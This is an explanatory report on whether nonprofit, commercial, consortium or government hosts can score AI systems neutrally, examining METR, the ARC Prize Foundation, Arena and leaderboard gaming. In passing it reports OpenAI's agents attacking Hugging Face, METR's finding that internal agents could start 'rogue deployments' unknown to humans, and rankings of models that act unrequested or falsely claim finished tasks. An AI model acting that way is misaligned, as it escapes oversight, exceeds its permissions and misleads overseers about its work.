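# Who can credibly host neutral infrastructure for scoring AI systems

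## What a scoring host controls and how it can be captured

A scoring host is an organisation that runs the tests, rankings or assessments people use to compare AI systems. Buyers use its scores to choose products, investors to value companies, and officials and managers to decide whether a system is safe to release. Developers, the companies and research groups that build the systems, gain or lose by the results, so they have reason to influence the host. A host is captured when its choices come to serve the developers it scores, or some other narrow interest, instead of the people who use its scores.

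Without outside hosts, developers score their own systems. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described this as standard practice at a workshop in October 2024, saying companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). An outside host improves on this only if it is harder for developers to influence than their own staff.

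### From a task to a published score

Suppose a host wants to compare how well AI models repair faulty software. It collects tasks, say 500 faults from real programs, and decides to count a repair as successful if the program then passes a set of checks. The choice of tasks already favours some models over others. If one model scores 80 on programming and 60 on mathematics, and a rival scores the reverse, they tie at 70 when the two subjects are weighted equally. If programming gets 60% of the weight, the first model leads by 72 to 68.

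In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) traced parts of today's testing to developers' efforts to market new models by their coding and mathematics results. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations leave out how often a model creates security flaws in software. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so he has a commercial interest in calling existing tests inadequate. His example still holds, because ranking models by the repairs they complete could produce the opposite order from ranking them by the flaws they introduce.

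The host also decides who sees the questions. If they appear in a model's training data, the model can score well by recall, a problem known as contamination. Many hosts therefore keep a held-out test set, made up of questions they do not publish. But many leading models run only on their developers' computers, so a host that tests one has to send the developer its questions with every run and rely on the developer's promise not to retain them.

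Limits on how often a developer may submit matter because a developer can raise its published score without improving its model, by testing many variants and publishing only the best result. If ten variants each have a 70% chance of solving any given task, luck alone spreads their scores over 500 tasks with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500). A developer who enters one variant should expect a score of 70%, while one who tries all ten and publishes only the best should expect about 73%, because the highest of ten random draws lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Private testing, in which a host scores an unreleased system for its developer without publishing the result, makes this selection possible. It also favours developers with many variants to try, even when the host offers everyone the same terms.

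During the run, the host sets the model's instructions, tools, time, computing power, and number of attempts. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Those conditions reveal little of what a model built to work for hours with software tools can do. Identical settings will suit some models better than others, but letting each developer pick its own favors the developers that can spare the most staff for tuning. The host has to choose one approach and should disclose which.

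After scoring, someone decides whether a bad result may stay private. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observed that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Outsiders rarely learn enough to tell whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Developers still need some say before publication, because hosts make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would give them a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions.

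Every test also produces records of the models' answers, their scores and, on some sites, the votes of human judges. Developers can train on these records, so a host that shares them with only some developers gives those developers an advantage in the next round of scoring.

### Leaderboards, benchmark owners and evaluators inside companies

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems. Its operator controls who enters, how many times, and what the public sees. Arena, for example, is a commercial site that ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers. A benchmark owner controls a set of tasks and the rule for marking them, but often lets others run the test. The owner can guard the questions well and still have no control over the settings a developer used to get an advertised score.

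An evaluator that assesses risk inside a company does a different job from a scoring host. It may test unreleased systems, read internal records and interview staff, and it produces a reasoned judgment, often without a ranking. Brundage and colleagues call the rigorous form of this work "frontier AI auditing", meaning outside verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An embedded evaluator is an outsider whose access resembles an employee's.

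When a system is assessed inside a company, the developer makes many of the decisions that a leaderboard operator makes alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, holds that developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which lets the developer choose the timing. OpenAI counts reviews of its methods as outside assessment, alongside independent evaluations and probing by subject experts, but in a methods review OpenAI's own staff do the testing. Some developers also have a contractual right to remove information from a report before publication. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had used such a right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

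### Neutrality, independence and credibility

People arguing about hosts use "neutrality," "independence" and "credibility" almost interchangeably, which muddles their arguments. Neutrality means treating those scored equally, and independence means being free from their influence. Credibility is the evidence a reasonable outsider has for trusting the score.

A host owned by one developer would be wholly dependent on it but could still be neutral, scoring every model by the same rule. Carelessness or conviction could also lead a host with no ties to anyone to favour one type of model. Outsiders cannot inspect a host's motives, so they have to judge it by what they can see, such as who pays for it, who can dismiss its director, what its rules allow and whether anyone else can repeat its tests. A host also needs competence, because its independence is of little use if a model can fool it. Anthropic's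 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise, including an understanding of how tests of advanced models go wrong, alongside independence.

There is no agreed threshold for independence. The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of research organisations that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets the minimum that developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. Under these conditions, a developer could still pay an evaluator a flat fee. Anthropic's criteria rule out equity in the company and financial or operational dependence on it. Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to be free from political influence, and they want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

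Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applied the stricter standard that binds accountants, which would normally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under that standard. All of these standards concern conflicts of interest, meaning ties of money, career or friendship that could bias a judgment, whether or not they do. A conflict is a reason to examine a score more closely, but it does not show that the score is wrong.

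### The routes of capture

Payment is the most familiar route to capture. A host that depends on a developer's fees has reason to keep the client, and a developer with several hosts to choose from can pick a lenient one. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Donations can also influence a host if the donor owns a stake in a developer.

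Developers can influence a host without paying it if the host has access dependence, meaning it relies on models, information or free usage that they can withdraw. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described safety testing as resting on companies' voluntary cooperation. A host that wants to be invited back has a motive to be lenient. Deb Raji, an AI auditor and researcher, told the 2024 workshop that auditors lacked protection against retaliation.

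A host can also be captured through personal ties. The field is small, and people at scoring organizations and the companies they score move between the two, marry each other and share offices. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a revolving door between AI companies, evaluators and a common set of charitable funders. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines AEF-1, the Forum's December 2025 standard for independent evaluations, and argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a hypothetical evaluator whose sister still works at the company under test and offers him a post there, at four times his salary, during the evaluation. The criticism concerns what the standard would permit and does not establish that any evaluator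 has slanted a finding. Still, pending job offers are an odd omission, given how often staff in this field change jobs.

The last route to capture is control of the organisation itself, through ownership, board seats or the power to appoint and dismiss. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test but does not expressly forbid control by one. A rival in control would want a bad score, which is also capture. Developers also have the money to buy hosts outright. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, one of the four organisations it chose as assessors in November 2026, and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

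The state can control a scoring host. The US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). A centre in that position may have no obligations to developers but still face pressure to satisfy the government.

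A host can also fail by running out of money. When it shuts down, its questions go out of date, comparisons over time stop, and developers' own figures fill the gap, even though no score was distorted. Each funding source that a host turns down to stay independent makes closure more likely, and a host close to insolvency can't easily turn money down.

### The contest of September 2026

These were specialist concerns until the autumn of 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects the promises that followed to alarm over the attack. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay granting outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access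 to the company*, 2026). He named METR as an example and cited as precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" the same day. By 18 September, according to the AI Evaluator Forum, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also publicly supported embedding outside organisations. Companies including Anthropic also pledged, under a White House accord, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

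Once the principle had such support, the debate turned to who should do the work. Curi reported that the White House preferred the industry to police itself, and one official said the leading companies first had to agree on what they wanted. Some officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluation groups were too close to the top developers. Critics singled out individuals at METR for their ties to developers and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has heavily funded AI safety. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. METR replied that it took no funding from leading AI companies and that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the field told Curi that the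 research community had always been close-knit and that people from the companies were well suited to the work.

Rival proposals came from Musk, who suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, and from a former adviser to President Trump, who suggested the celebrated programmer John Carmack. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, objected that the companies' transparency measures depended entirely on their goodwill.

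Gyges made the same objection to METR in particular. METR had about 35 employees while Anthropic had thousands, and Anthropic could revoke any power METR held, whereas a bank cannot expel its supervisor. This part of the critique is the hardest to answer, because Amodei had invited the comparison with banking. Gyges also charged that the proposal amounted to deliberate sabotage of regulation, but that claim has much less support. METR itself published the evidence of its social ties to company staff.

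CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that policymakers worried about AI risks were relying more and more on evaluators who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written by an evaluator that OpenAI later chose, welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

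### Five candidates for the role

Some hosts are nonprofits that rely on donations and refuse developers' money. METR is the best-known example. Commercial platforms sell data, services or evaluations, sometimes to the developers they score. Open-data projects publish their tasks, code and results so that anyone can repeat the scoring. Industry consortia pool developers' money and expertise, and governments run testing centres with public funds. These types can also be combined. Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors, some for-profit and some nonprofit, supervised by a nonprofit whose standards would need government approval.

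Defenders of the five disagree about whether payment by the scored party changes the score, and whether a donation makes a host independent of AI companies or only makes its dependence less direct. Some think access matters more than money, since a developer can shut out a host it has never paid. They also disagree about whether a host can survive on funding free of conflicts of interest, since it may not have enough. Another disagreement is over what would stop an owner, a board or a government from selling, closing or redirecting a host after the public has come to rely on its scores.

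## The case for nonprofits that refuse developers' money

Supporters of nonprofit hosts that refuse developers' money argue that an evaluator funded by donors loses no income when it angers a developer. An evaluator that earns a fifth of its income from each of five developers loses 20% of its budget if one of them leaves over a damaging report, and it has to wonder how the other four will react to bad news.

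Investors in a commercial host want its value to rise, which may depend on selling services to developers or selling the host to one of them. A nonprofit has no shareholders to profit when a finding pleases a buyer. Its managers still have to keep donors happy, but most donors gain nothing if one model outranks another, and a host with many donors can keep operating if it loses any one of them. METR's *Why donate?* gives this as the reason for relying on a wide range of independent donors.

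### METR's rules and donors

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own. It is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. It also turns away gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", which rules out money an employee sends through a relative or a charitable fund.

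In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Its present rule is much stronger, since an evaluator that got 40% of its money from the staff of the companies it assessed could hardly call itself independent of them. But METR writes its own rules, and a future board in need of money could loosen them.

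METR has a published conflict-of-interest policy for conflicts that a ban on money can't prevent. It undertakes to reduce these where it can and to disclose the rest in the reports they affect. Under the policy's main test, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down the full details of any possible conflict, including what the person concerned contributed, and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it all would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is demanding because staff can't meet it just by feeling impartial. Its weakness is that METR's own people have to guess how an outsider would react, and members of a small field may find its friendships more ordinary than an outsider would. Disclosure partly makes up for this by letting readers judge for themselves. For instance, METR has told readers, in a passage Gyges quotes, that it works from a shared research centre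 that also hosts some AI company staff.

METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Some money comes through pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and some through grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body responsible for rules on general-purpose AI. Under the contract, METR advises the office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems.

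METR's long list of funders makes it less likely that one donor can dictate to it. But the list omits amounts, so it doesn't show METR's donor concentration, the share of donations that comes from the largest donor. A list of 20 donors could mean that each gives 5% of the total, or that one gives 60%. Some donors may also have their own ties to AI companies, which a ban on company money does not address.

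### What METR has published

In spring 2026 METR published the kind of criticism that supporters of this model have in mind. Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

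Five of the 16 participants first gave answers that implied higher risk. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) pointed out in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR also wrote an updated review that allowed for the corrections it expected from Anthropic, but recommended that readers use the original.

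A paid reviewer might have found the same faults, but METR had no fee to lose by publishing them. However, the terms of this trial arrangement let Anthropic veto publication, which it chose not to do.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contained unwelcome findings for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four developers had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The companies had no right to approve this report, though METR had needed approval for some earlier ones. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had still affected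 some of its judgment calls, and funding from donations does not remove that dependence.

Donations also let METR study questions that few AI companies would pay it to study. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks in their own projects when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they thought AI was making them faster. The figure applies to the tools of early 2025, and by February METR (2026) had newer data on how AI speeds up developers. Donors who give because they fear AI will soon speed up its own development had little reason to welcome the 2025 result, or METR's agreement that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk. Both are evidence against the suspicion that donor-funded evaluators have to keep their donors alarmed.

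In August 2026, METR also published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. Publishing findings gives METR no power over a developer, and METR once clarified that it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. The argument for how METR is funded requires only that it can publish evidence a developer would rather not see published.

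### The ARC Prize Foundation's rules

Another nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, accepts developers' money and relies on other safeguards. François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded it in 2024 to run ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made of puzzles that people can solve but AI systems struggle with. In November 2025, the foundation announced its first donations from AI developers, five of which sponsored the third version of the benchmark, according to its *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*.

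In March 2026, ARC Prize Foundation's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* listed Google as the largest donor with a disclosed sum, at $100,000. That was 14% of the roughly $714,000 in disclosed gifts, a modest share, although the list gives no amount for the venture capital firm a16z. Most of the other donors were individuals, investors and smaller technology companies. METR's rules would have excluded Google's gift and the $5,000 from Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google.

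The ARC Prize Foundation still has AI developers among its funders. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, sets out how it keeps their money from influencing the scores. Sponsors get no privileged access to secret questions and can't delay a result. Board members and staff must disclose shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs with any developer whose models the foundation tests, and must stay out of decisions about that developer. The foundation runs its tests with open-source code, and for the first two versions of ARC-AGI it publishes the models' answers, costs and scores on individual tasks. Three outside academics review its methods but do not check every result.

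Developers whose models the foundation tests must agree not to retain its secret questions. The foundation calls these questions "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak. It compares scores on the public and semi-private questions over time, since a narrowing gap can signal a leak. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It shares a separate private set with only a few trusted parties.

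Commercial models qualify for the verified leaderboard only if the service that sells them takes in more than $10 million a month. The foundation reasons that large commercial services face pressure to make models that work well beyond its puzzles. The rule keeps small commercial developers off the leaderboard unless they publish their full solution and the foundation picks it for verification.

When the foundation tests an unreleased model, it promises to publish the results within 30 days of the model's public release. If the developer never releases the model, the deadline never arrives, and a poor result could stay private. But the foundation refuses to let developers use its tests for repeated tuning, which limits how far they could exploit this gap.

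Because the code is open and the puzzles are fixed, a donor has little room to influence any single score. It could achieve more by influencing the design of the next benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation states in its testing policy that sponsors get no special influence over the development of its benchmarks, but that is hard to reconcile with what it tells prospective donors. It offers them the chance to join advisory groups "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria" and says it may invite significant contributors onto its board. This does not show that any developer has shaped a benchmark, but the foundation would be more credible if it excluded developers from the offer.

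### What nonprofit status requires

Both organisations present their nonprofit status as a reason to trust them. In the United States, "nonprofit" usually means an organisation exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. Such an organisation must pursue a charitable, scientific, educational or similar purpose, and it can't distribute profits to insiders. It may run a surplus but must spend it on its purpose. It may also pay market salaries, and its board can use pay at commercial companies as a guide.

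Most of these organisations must also file a public annual return, Form 990, which shows income, spending, board members' names and senior staff's pay. An organisation has four and a half months after its financial year ends to file and can get six months more, so a gift made in January 2026 may not appear in a public return until November 2027. A public charity can also withhold its donors' names from the public copy, so METR and the ARC Prize Foundation both disclose more about their donors than the law requires.

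Some projects don't file their own tax return. The *ARC Prize Foundation* page on the donation site Every.org lists the Edward Charles Foundation as the project's host. In the usual form of this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives gifts for many projects and files one return for all of them, so outsiders learn little from the return about any single project.

The law also lets a charity rely heavily on a few donors. A charity that lives on donations generally counts as publicly supported if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. Gifts from any one individual, company or private foundation count towards that third only up to 2% of total support, while grants from governments and other publicly supported charities usually count in full. Suppose a host raises $30 million from one billionaire and $20 million from other public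 charities. Only $1 million of the billionaire's gift counts, so public support is $21 million, or 42% of the total, and the host passes the test even though one person supplies 60% of its money. A host that fails the test normally becomes a private foundation, which is still a nonprofit.

These rules let a nonprofit charge the developers it scores, so METR's refusal of their money goes beyond its legal duties. The law also leaves open who sits on the board. Two of the three board members the ARC Prize Foundation names, Chollet and Knoop, also work at Ndea, an AI research company. The foundation's recusal rule applies to them, but tax law would let them stay on the board even if Ndea competed with the developers under test. The law also doesn't regulate whom staff know, where they used to work, or which companies donors have invested in. Bak-Coleman asks whether putting a 501(c)(3) organisation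 between evaluators and AI companies really cuts off influence, and the legal form alone does not.

### The costs of refusing developers' money

METR has to compete for staff with the companies whose money it refuses. In its fundraising appeal, METR said that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they train their models and build their safeguards. Judging those arguments takes people who could otherwise work for the developers, and METR named hiring such people as the main constraint on its work. According to *Careers*, METR offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, but as a nonprofit it cannot add shares, as developers can.

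If METR's roughly 35 employees cost an average of $500,000 each per year, donors would have to give $17.5 million annually for payroll alone. METR acknowledged that fundraising limited its recruitment to some degree, especially as pay at AI companies soared. Its stricter rule on gifts makes fundraising harder because it excludes people who understand the work well and became rich from the AI boom. Under the earlier rule, such donors could have supplied almost half of its funding.

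The ARC Prize Foundation needs less money to score a model on puzzles than METR needs to investigate a company, but it also has to ration its work. It spends no more than $10,000 per run and admits that a small nonprofit can't test every model people ask it to. Apollo Research wants the field to work more like larger, established industries, and argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work.

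## The case for commercial hosts

Commercial hosts can raise far more money than charities because they have something to sell. Arena, which ranks AI models by its visitors' votes, had annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). That is nearly six times the estimate of METR's payroll above. Arena lets visitors use expensive models for free in return for their votes, and it needs many votes because halving the random error in a model's rating takes four times as many.

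Supporters of commercial hosts also argue that a company that sells evaluations would hurt its own business by selling rankings. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, makes this argument about Arena in *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*. Arena's paid evaluations use the same voters and methods as its public leaderboard, so any suspicion that paying customers get better treatment would make both less valuable.

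Suppose a developer offers Arena $10 million for a higher ranking, and exposure would cost Arena a year's revenue, or $100 million. Taking the bribe would lose money on average if the chance of exposure were above 10%. Arena's shareholders have more to lose, because investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026. If exposure destroyed that value, the bribe would lose money on average even if the chance of exposure were only one in 300.

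The argument from reputation holds for a crude sale of rankings, but it is weaker for favours that outsiders can't see or that managers could defend as good service, such as extra private tests or more data. The developers who pay Arena need other people to believe its ranking is fair, whether or not it is. Credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate, have long made the same argument. Sacra itself describes the opposite risk in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, because the companies that compete on Arena's public leaderboard also pay it for private evaluations.

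### From research project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site as Chatbot Arena in May 2023. LMSYS (2024), the academic group behind it, said the project was funded entirely by gifts of money, cloud computing or API credits, with "no strings attached". API credits give free use of a company's models, so some of the gifts probably came from companies on the leaderboard. Arena therefore depended to some extent on AI companies for access to their models before it had anything to sell.

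In April 2025 the founders formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., to pay for improvements. They said no corporation would influence its testing (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The following month the company, by then called LMArena, announced $100 million in seed funding. It promised to test every model fairly and said "commercial sustainability should never come at the cost of community trust".

LMArena began selling its AI Evaluations service in September 2025. Developers and other businesses pay for detailed analysis of how models perform with its users. In January 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, when its annualised revenue was $30 million. It later shortened its name to Arena, and in October it raised $200 million more, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

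Annualised revenue is a recent period's income scaled up to a year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. Constantin reported that Arena's chief executive acknowledged the income was consumption-based and not recurring. Customers pay for the evaluations they use, so a few large developers could cut Arena's income quickly by ordering less.

Arena's rules offer no way to buy a place on the leaderboard. A model qualifies if the public can use it and it has enough votes for a stable rating. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's April 2026 policy, sets the minimum at 1,000 votes. Arena says that once it starts testing a public model, it can't stop the process and will publish the score. This protects readers well because a developer can't hide a bad result for a model that is already public.

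Arena treats unreleased models differently. They appear under codenames, and their developers receive the results privately and can withdraw a model before testing ends. Developers can test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints", so Arena decides who gets a test when capacity runs short. Its policy does not forbid it from putting paying customers first.

### Shareholders and customers

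Arena's published investor lists don't support the claim, made by some business-data sites, that AI developers own shares in the company. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* also calls the companies that Arena ranks its "backers". Venture capital firm a16z and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led Arena's seed round. UC Investments and another venture firm, Felicis, led the January 2026 round. *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), from Arena's law firm Cooley, names six other participants, all of them investment firms.

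AI developers appear as Arena's customers rather than its owners. Arena sells its evaluations to "enterprises, model labs, and developers", according to its *FAQ*. In April 2025, before the paid service existed, SiliconANGLE named Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as Arena's partners. Calling them "backers" is fair if the word means companies whose money supports Arena. None of the published investor lists names a leading developer, but one could still have a small holding, because the seed list ends with "and others".

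Arena's investors have stakes in the companies it ranks. TechCrunch lists OpenAI among a16z's investments. Khosla Ventures, which led the October 2026 round with Lightspeed, was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic. Salesforce, which sells AI agents and has built its own models, also invested in that round through its venture arm. An investor with shares in both Arena and OpenAI could gain from a ranking that favoured OpenAI, but it would also lose if the favouritism were discovered. Sharing investors with Arena does not give OpenAI a vote in Arena's affairs.

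Arena's founders have their own links to developers. Anastasios Angelopoulos was a student researcher at Google DeepMind, and Wei-Lin Chiang did research at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Contrary Research. METR's critics object to similar career ties, so the same objection applies to Arena even though it is a commercial company.

The customers matter more now that Arena also scores behaviour related to safety. In October 2026 it introduced a ranking of how often models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Because developers pay Arena, outsiders have a reason to want the evidence behind the order, especially since Arena announced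 the ranking by saying that the world needed a neutral third party. The payments themselves are no reason to think the order is wrong.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Researchers at Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models Arena ranks, led the most detailed investigation of Arena, with co-authors from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) discloses that some of the researchers had submitted models to Arena, and that the team began the work after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

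The researchers assembled about two million votes and records on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removed private tests from the data it released, so they also collected 5,864 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025. In each comparison, they asked the two anonymous models who they were, and many named their maker. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so these comparisons did not distort the rankings.

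The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images in the run-up to the release of Meta's Llama 4 models. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. These counts assume that the models' outputs identified their makers correctly, and they leave out 14 anonymous models whose makers the researchers could not identify. Meta's lead may be untypical because the three-month study period ended just before it released Llama 4.

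Developers with more models on the site also see more of its users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that open models made up 40.9% of its comparisons. Adding the open-weight and open-source shares gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena was right that the smaller figure alone would mislead, but the data is still concentrated in two companies.

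Some of this imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. In the researchers' samples, individual models from OpenAI and Google each peaked at about 34% of a day's comparisons, while the one from Reka, a small developer, never exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a sensible way to run a popular website, but it also gives the leading developers more data to learn from.

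The researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model to measure the value of Arena data. When none of the training examples came from Arena, the model beat a Meta model in 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions drawn from Arena. When 70% came from Arena, it won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the training had made it better at winning comparisons on Arena-style questions without making it more knowledgeable.

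LMArena objected that another AI model had judged the answers, and that ArenaHard is a fixed test rather than the Arena itself. This limits what we can conclude from the 112%, because although ArenaHard's rankings closely track Arena's, a model trained to do well on ArenaHard might gain less with human voters. The experiment still gives good reason to think that Arena's data helps, because 7.3% of the questions Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 came back word for word in January.

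Arena had also stopped showing many models without announcing it. It officially listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had almost disappeared from comparisons in March and April 2025. Together, the official and unannounced removals covered 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. Arena removed open models somewhat more often, but many of the removals reflect the models' age.

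Removing models can distort a ranking even when the host treats every developer alike. Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. If A beats B and B beats C, the method predicts that A would beat C. That prediction can be wrong if A met B mainly on easy English questions and B met C mainly on programming. In the researchers' simulation of four models, the type of task changed halfway through, and removing one model at that point changed the order of all four. The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows that the error can happen but not how many real rankings were wrong.

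LMArena denied that it had an "unstated policy" on private testing, and its published rules partly support this. In 2024, LMSYS had described private tests of unreleased models and said that developers would get the results privately, but it had not said that a developer could test many variants at once and choose among them. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, noting that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues explained that Cohere's private tests were part of the study and that the company had run none before.

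### What the best of 27 gains

If model A leads model B by *d* points on Arena, A should win a share 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded table.

For two evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues derive a standard error of about 347 ÷ √*n* points for a score after *n* votes, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants with independent errors, it can expect the highest score to be almost 13 points too high, because the highest of 27 random draws lies on average two standard deviations above the mean. At 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's 2026 policy, the standard error is 11 points and the expected excess is 22 points.

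The researchers used a simpler formula, which multiplies the standard error by √(2 ln *N*) for *N* variants. This gives 16 points for 27 variants at 3,000 votes, which is too high because the formula is accurate only for very large numbers of variants. For 50 variants it gives nearly 18 points, while the exact average is about 14. LMArena's analysis put the gain at around 11 points. The two sides therefore disagreed by only a few points for equally good variants.

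The researchers and LMArena disagreed more about variants that really differ. The paper's simulation showed a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, and LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. That criticism is fair. The researchers had no access to the scores of Meta's private variants, so they can't tell how much Meta gained.

The researchers ran two small trials on the real site. They first entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped. But this means the gap could be due to luck, and a developer could benefit from it by keeping the higher score. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, though two versions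 are too few to establish a typical spread.

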